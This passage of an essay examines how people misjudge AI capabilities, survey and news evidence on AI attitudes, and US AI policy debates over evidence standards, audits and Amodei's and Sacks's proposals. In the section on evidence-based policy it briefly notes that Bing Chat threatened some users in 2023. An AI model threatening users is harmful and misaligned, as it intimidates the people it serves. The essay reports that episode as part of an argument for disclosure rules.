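| OpenAI's model solved most of the open mathematical questions it tried in October | False (fewer than one in ten) | Overestimating AI |

Someone who believes every impressive claim and someone who believes none would each get two of the four right. A single score would hide that difference, so researchers should report the two kinds of error separately. They should also ask how confident people are, to measure calibration. All four statements were false in October 2025, but researchers would have to update the answers for every new round.

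News reports can also distort surveys. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users of its AI model, Claude. About 33% said AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and 4% said their entire job. These figures add up to 51%, but that total includes everyone who said 30% or more. The headline would be right only if almost everyone in the 30–60% group had meant at least 50%. Only 18% clearly put the share above 60%. The respondents had also chosen to use Claude, so their answers are a poor guide to what other workers think.

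### Experts are more hopeful

Surveys that compare the public with AI experts usually ask whether AI will be good for people, not what it can do. In a Pew Research Center survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women did.

The size of the gap between experts and the public depends on who counts as an expert. Based on Pew's figures, 58% of experts would be positive if four fifths of them were men, and just under 50% would be if half were men. Both figures are far above the public's, but a news story that reports "what experts think" as one number hides a large disagreement between male and female experts.

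Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* found that most adults expected AI to eliminate jobs, while experts were more divided. Elon University's *Poll* of 1,005 adults in July 2025 found the public considerably more negative than experts about AI's effects on curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and more likely to answer "don't know". The university had earlier asked several hundred experts the same questions, though they were not a random sample of the field.

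Americans expect less from AI than Anthropic's staff do, and they expect more harm from it than experts do. Both differences are about the future, not errors about what AI can do now. Someone can know how well a model writes code and still think AI will make life worse.

The same caution applies to polls of public sentiment. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an index based on more than 7,300 US adults in October 2026, which put sentiment about AI at 42 out of 100, or slightly negative. No test result could show what that score should be.

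### What else could cause the gap

Many people now have firsthand evidence of what AI can do. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. But someone who uses a free or outdated model may conclude that AI can't do a task that the best model can.

Even people with the newest model may not notice much progress. If last year's model could already suggest a good dinner recipe, this year's can't do much better. An employee who gives AI a week's programming work sees a dramatic change over the same period. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a similar divide between most people, who find AI "only modestly useful", and heavy users and builders, many of whom are frightened by what it could become. This account is plausible and would explain why the public and Anthropic's staff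 agree about the present but predict such different futures.

However, people who use AI more are sometimes less worried about it. In Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it. Using AI may reassure people, or people whose jobs feel safe may be more willing to try it.

The survey also found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies. Distrust can be a sensible response to a history of exaggerated announcements, but it can also lead people to reject accurate ones. For example, someone who ignores everything OpenAI says about its models will also ignore its announcement of a proof that has been verified by Lean, a program that checks proofs.

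Politics probably explains less about views of AI than it does about views of climate change, since Anthropic found little difference between the parties.

Social media and newspapers give people different pictures of AI. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about the use of language models in health. The material was generally positive and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024. TikTok videos and Reddit posts paid less attention to risks than news articles and press releases did. Someone who hears about medical chatbots mainly on TikTok could therefore overestimate them without having read a misleading news story.

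Some people can't keep up with developments in AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and identifies the pace of new information as one of the professionals' main difficulties. People who don't work in AI have less time and less reason to follow it.

### Whether news coverage changes beliefs

Zhou and colleagues cite studies and polls suggesting that public attitudes to new technologies can "mirror the news media's stance". This correlation could arise because news influences its audience, because editors print what their audience already believes, or because the press and the public both react to the same events.

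Comparisons between countries also make it hard to separate the effect of news coverage on attitudes from other influences. In Piper and Pearman's sample, North American stories about AI were more often negative than stories from China, India and the Middle East. International polls also tend to find people in China more positive about AI than Americans are. But these places differ in economic growth, press freedom and much else, and with only a few regions to compare, many of those differences would correlate with attitudes about as well as news coverage does.

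Few studies of attitudes to AI examine the news. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, 12.4% used experiments within surveys, and 3.2% analyzed news coverage. An ordinary survey can find that people who read more about AI know more about it, but it can't show that reading is the cause, because people who know more may choose to read more.

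A survey repeated before and after a major story gives somewhat better evidence, and *The AI expectations gap* includes one. Between the survey's two rounds, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Morning Consult then asked another 7,613 adults the same questions from September 17 to 24. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. Even if each round had only 3,000 usable answers, a five-point rise would be nearly four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

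The growth implied by the median person's answers rose only slightly, from 5.4% to 5.6%. People may have concluded that AI was getting better at science without expecting much more from it at work, which would have been a reasonable response to a mathematical proof.

The news probably contributed to the rise, but the survey can't show which story contributed, or whether people learned of it from a newspaper, a friend or a post on X. Each round also sampled different people. A survey of the same people in both months could have compared those who had seen the coverage with those who hadn't. Even then, the people who saw it might have been following AI more closely for other reasons.

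Random assignment solves that problem. Nikolova and Angrisani's study of AI news measured trust, not knowledge of what AI can do. To measure knowledge, researchers could offer a free daily selection of AI stories to a random half of a large group, then give everyone a test like the one above after two months. Suppose half of those offered the stories read them, nobody else sees them, and the group with the offer scores 3 percentage points higher on average. The offer can have helped only those who read the stories, so reading them raised their scores by an average of 6 percentage points (3/0.5).

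Researchers could also randomly assign some readers stories that quote two opposed experts and others stories in which the reporter states which side the evidence supports. Laboratory experiments on balanced reports usually measure beliefs within minutes of a single article. Tracking readers over two months of ordinary reading would show whether the effect lasts when they can also try the technology themselves.

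## How misjudged capabilities affect AI law

Voters seldom choose a candidate because of what AI models can do, so lawmakers usually hear their beliefs about AI's abilities mixed with worries about jobs, safety and electricity bills. An observer quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) said voters signaled in the November 2026 midterm elections that they were "unhappy about AI". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill.

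Legislators who know that voters are unhappy about AI still don't know what to put in a law. Someone who expects AI to take their job and someone who thinks AI is a useless product that raises their electricity bill may vote the same way, though they hold nearly opposite beliefs about what it can do. In September, the House acted first on electricity. Saunders (2026) points out in *AIPolitics 29* that while Speaker Mike Johnson was telling television audiences that companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, the House was preparing to vote that week on who should pay for power infrastructure.

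Legislators also learn about AI from the news and the people it quotes. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that Washington is losing patience with AI executives and sees them as a political liability. A lawmaker who is tired of these executives may also ignore their warnings when outside tests support them. Balanced stories could also confuse lawmakers, since Koehler's participants became worse at telling which issues economists agreed on enough to guide policy.

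Even accurate beliefs may be out of date by the time a bill passes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now produces most of the leading developers' code. A bill that takes two years to pass could easily rest on testimony about models nobody uses anymore.

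### Who gives evidence to agencies

Congress leaves much of the detail of US law to federal agencies. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite anyone to comment in writing, and consider the comments before it issues the final rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence in such comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information that 10 agencies had issued about AI. Removing short comments, duplicates and unreadable files left 2,664, and they used a language model to extract every source these cited.

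Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group (709), but cited relatively little. The table compares the other groups with businesses, for comments of the same length:

| Who commented | Citations of all kinds | Citations of research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
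| Trade associations | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

These results don't fit the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical research. Tran and colleagues think the results conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls may be a way to delay regulation. That inference goes further than the data, because a company that describes a test of its own product is offering evidence even if it cites nothing, and a link to a website, the type of source businesses used most, may lead to a detailed technical report.

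More than half of the 779 organizations and people in one part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. According to the paper's discussion, businesses cited their own research most often, but in its table self-citations make up 16% of the research works that businesses cited and 40% of those that universities cited. When businesses cited their own research, though, 64% of it had not yet gone through peer review.

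The study left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them written by individuals, so it can't show how much ordinary people's beliefs matter to agencies. It also doesn't show whether the evidence changed any rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

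### How much evidence a law needs

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted practices "rooted in science and fact", but he also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

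Several of California's members of Congress had urged the veto in stronger terms, writing to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued more generally that year, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines, and for a blueprint matching possible policies to different conditions in society. The blueprint is a good idea, because lawmakers who agree in advance on what evidence would justify a law can't easily demand stronger evidence later.

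Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable, but think that requiring strong evidence before regulating can stop lawmakers from ever getting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on disasters that haven't happened.

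Casper and colleagues' solution depends on separating two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass process rules, because many of them produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15, including registering frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the US federal government had only one of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, while the European Union had nine.

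Most of these rules require companies to write things down, but lawyers commonly advise companies not to, because an opposing lawyer could show a jury an engineer's email about a dangerous design. If AI developers follow that advice, people who later sue them may find very little written evidence.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that developers may find the paperwork a burden, and they reply that several large developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that the information could lead to stricter rules, and they reply that this would happen because lawmakers found it persuasive. The second reply is convincing. On the first, they are too quick to call the burden of accidentally requiring extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with AI's risks to society. They should compare a requirement's burden with how much that requirement would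 help, not with all of AI's risks.

### The tobacco comparison and the authors' interests

Casper and colleagues print three very similar quotations, without saying who wrote them, to show that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action, and the third is from the letter to Newsom.

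The similarity shows that lawmakers can't judge such a demand by its wording, but it doesn't show that the letter's authors were insincere. The Surgeon General had reported on the hazards of smoking the year before the doctor testified, whereas in 2024 there was much less evidence that AI could help kill large numbers of people. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group.

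Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 article for leaving out authors' company ties. Five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, but the article listed only their university posts. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had helped found companies such as World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving their personal views. Casper and colleagues reply that the note didn't identify the authors or the companies.

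Casper and colleagues are right about disclosure, since a policymaker shouldn't have to search for an author's company. But "conveniently hidden" is an overstatement, because founders of well-known companies are easy to look up. The other 12 authors signed the same argument, and it should be judged on its merits. The dispute was also friendlier than the charge suggests, as Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Dawn Song, another of the article's authors, for discussions.

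### The California report and the laws that followed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to lead a report on how California should govern AI. Five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article worked on it. Yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended much of what Casper and colleagues wanted, including public disclosure, outside assessments, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm. It kept the emphasis on marginal risk, but argued that evidence includes predictions, simulations and history as well as harm that has already happened. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

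By June 2025, nine months after the veto, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, and OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. These findings greatly weakened the claim that there was little evidence of such danger.

Bommasani and colleagues also use tobacco as an example, though they say they aren't suggesting that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. In 1966 the United States began requiring a single line on cigarette packs warning that smoking might be hazardous. Companies had lobbied for this mild wording and fought stronger warnings, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The weak federal rule then overrode stronger efforts by states. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure isn't enough without independent checks, because a company can publish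 information and still mislead people about it.

Their account of the oil industry is less careful. They write that ExxonMobil modeled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the share of the company's projections that passed a test. They also overstate the industry's internal evidence by calling it "conclusive". These errors don't undermine the main lesson, but they do show that a report on evidence-based policy can also spread a misreported number.

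California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same basic measures in several American and international rules, which suggests that lawmakers with different views of the risk can still agree on disclosure.

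Requirements for outside evaluation have made less progress. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for regular independent evaluation, which goes beyond what California and New York require. *The Frontier Act*, a draft U.S. House bill from July 2026, would have licensed outside organizations to assess very large developers. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

### What each mistake costs

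A simple example shows why lawmakers might need less evidence for some rules than for others. Suppose a rule costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. If the loss has a probability *p* of occurring without the rule, the rule saves 100*p* on average, so it is worth passing when *p* is above 10%. Lawmakers who misjudge the risk may choose wrongly:

| Risk lawmakers believe | True risk | What they do | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice | Waste |
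|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | Reject the rule | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 30% | 2% | Pass the rule | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 15% | 60% | Pass the rule | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, lawmakers badly underestimate the risk but still make the right choice. A mistaken belief about AI does harm here only if it puts their estimate of the risk on the opposite side of 10% from the true risk.

The example assumes that the rule always works and costs the same whether or not the danger is real. It also assumes that lawmakers act on their estimate, care only about the average result, and can measure lives and money on one scale. If the rule worked half the time, it would be worth passing only when the risk was above 20%.

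Underestimating the risk looks like the worse mistake only because the rule imposes a small burden. Lawmakers who overestimate the danger can lose at most 10, while those who underestimate it can lose up to 90. If the rule also blocked useful medical research, raising its total burden to 60, they could lose up to 60 by overestimating the danger and up to 40 by underestimating it. This supports Casper and colleagues' distinction, as long as process rules impose little burden.

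Lawmakers can use the same numbers to work out how much evidence is worth. Suppose they think the true risk is equally likely to be 30% or 2%. The average is 16%, so they pass the rule and pay 10. If a test told them the true figure first, they would pay 10 in one case and accept an expected loss of 2 in the other, for an average of 6. The test would save them 4 on average, so they should be willing to pay up to that much for it, provided the result comes before any disaster. If they refused to require the test until someone proved that the risk was high, they would lose this benefit.

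### Amodei's proposals

On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would also have to wait before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government would gain the power to slow frontier AI development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days and reports that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

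The first three elements are process rules that would produce evidence. The last two restrict what developers can do, so they need a stronger case.

Anthropic seems to have accepted a version of this distinction in a draft bill it showed lawmakers in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would examine frontier models periodically, but the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Imminent risk is a high bar, and someone who fears a sudden jump in AI's abilities might think the government would act too late.

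The draft would also override some state AI laws. In his November essay, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. How well the draft fits that position depends on which state laws it would override. The tobacco case is a reason to read the clause on state laws closely. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that states should keep their full authority until Congress passes a strong law.

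Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", which describes much of Washington better than the industry. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. But agreement among the largest developers isn't enough to show that the rules are good, because they might all gain from rules that smaller companies can't afford.

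### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and startups can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion.

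The objection is strong only if the rules cover small companies. Anthropic's June proposal applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). Those terms would exempt most of the small custom models that Sacks says the plan would hurt. But *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes him as saying that the October draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed limit on computing does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, so a startup's protection would depend on the revenue and spending limits in the final text.

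Newsom had the opposite worry about SB 1047, that a law aimed at large models would miss dangerous small ones. Both worries can be right, because the number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be able to adjust limits based on this number, and even replace the measure, as the technology changes.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability (lawsuits over harm a product causes) than on government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This would spare harmless startups the cost of audits. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Tobacco lawsuits did bring out the evidence, but decades too late for many smokers. Amodei wants regulation as well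 as liability, and writes that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

The two men also disagree about the danger. In an interview in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Yet they could disagree about the law even if they agreed about the danger. If the true risk in the earlier example were 30%, the rule would be worth passing at a cost of 10 but not at a cost of 40, and Sacks could believe that harm to startups raises the cost that high.

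### What a citizen would need to know

Knowing that Anthropic might gain from the rules, or that venture capitalists might gain from their absence, tells a citizen to check both arguments but not which is right. These facts would help more:

| What a citizen needs to know | Finding that would help Amodei | Finding that would help Sacks | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much danger AI adds | Novices with AI do far better at a dangerous task than novices with a search engine | The two groups do about equally well | Outside trials using safe stand-ins for the dangerous task |
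| Whom the rules would cover | A few very large developers | Many startups | The bill's text and a count of companies above each limit |
| What compliance costs | Little more than developers already spend | Large sums that don't shrink with company size | Accounts from companies that already follow California's law |
| Whether outside testing works | Evaluators find serious problems that the company missed | Evaluators mostly repeat the company's findings | Both sets of findings, published side by side |

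Some of this evidence would have to cover models the public can't use. On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen note that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. A report published with a model's release would come too late to warn anyone about such an ability. Registering models before release, as Casper and colleagues suggest, would at least let the government know they exist.

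Citizens would also need to trust the testers. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results. That would stop developers from paying more for favorable results, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an agency could choose the evaluators and pay them from it.

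Another option is for the government to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) thinks this could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns about a proposed federal framework that would require the government to evaluate each model before release but let the developer go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Such a rule would depend on the agency having enough staff and equipment to finish on time. Government testing would also partly answer Sacks's objection, because taxpayers would bear much of the fixed cost that he says startups can't afford.
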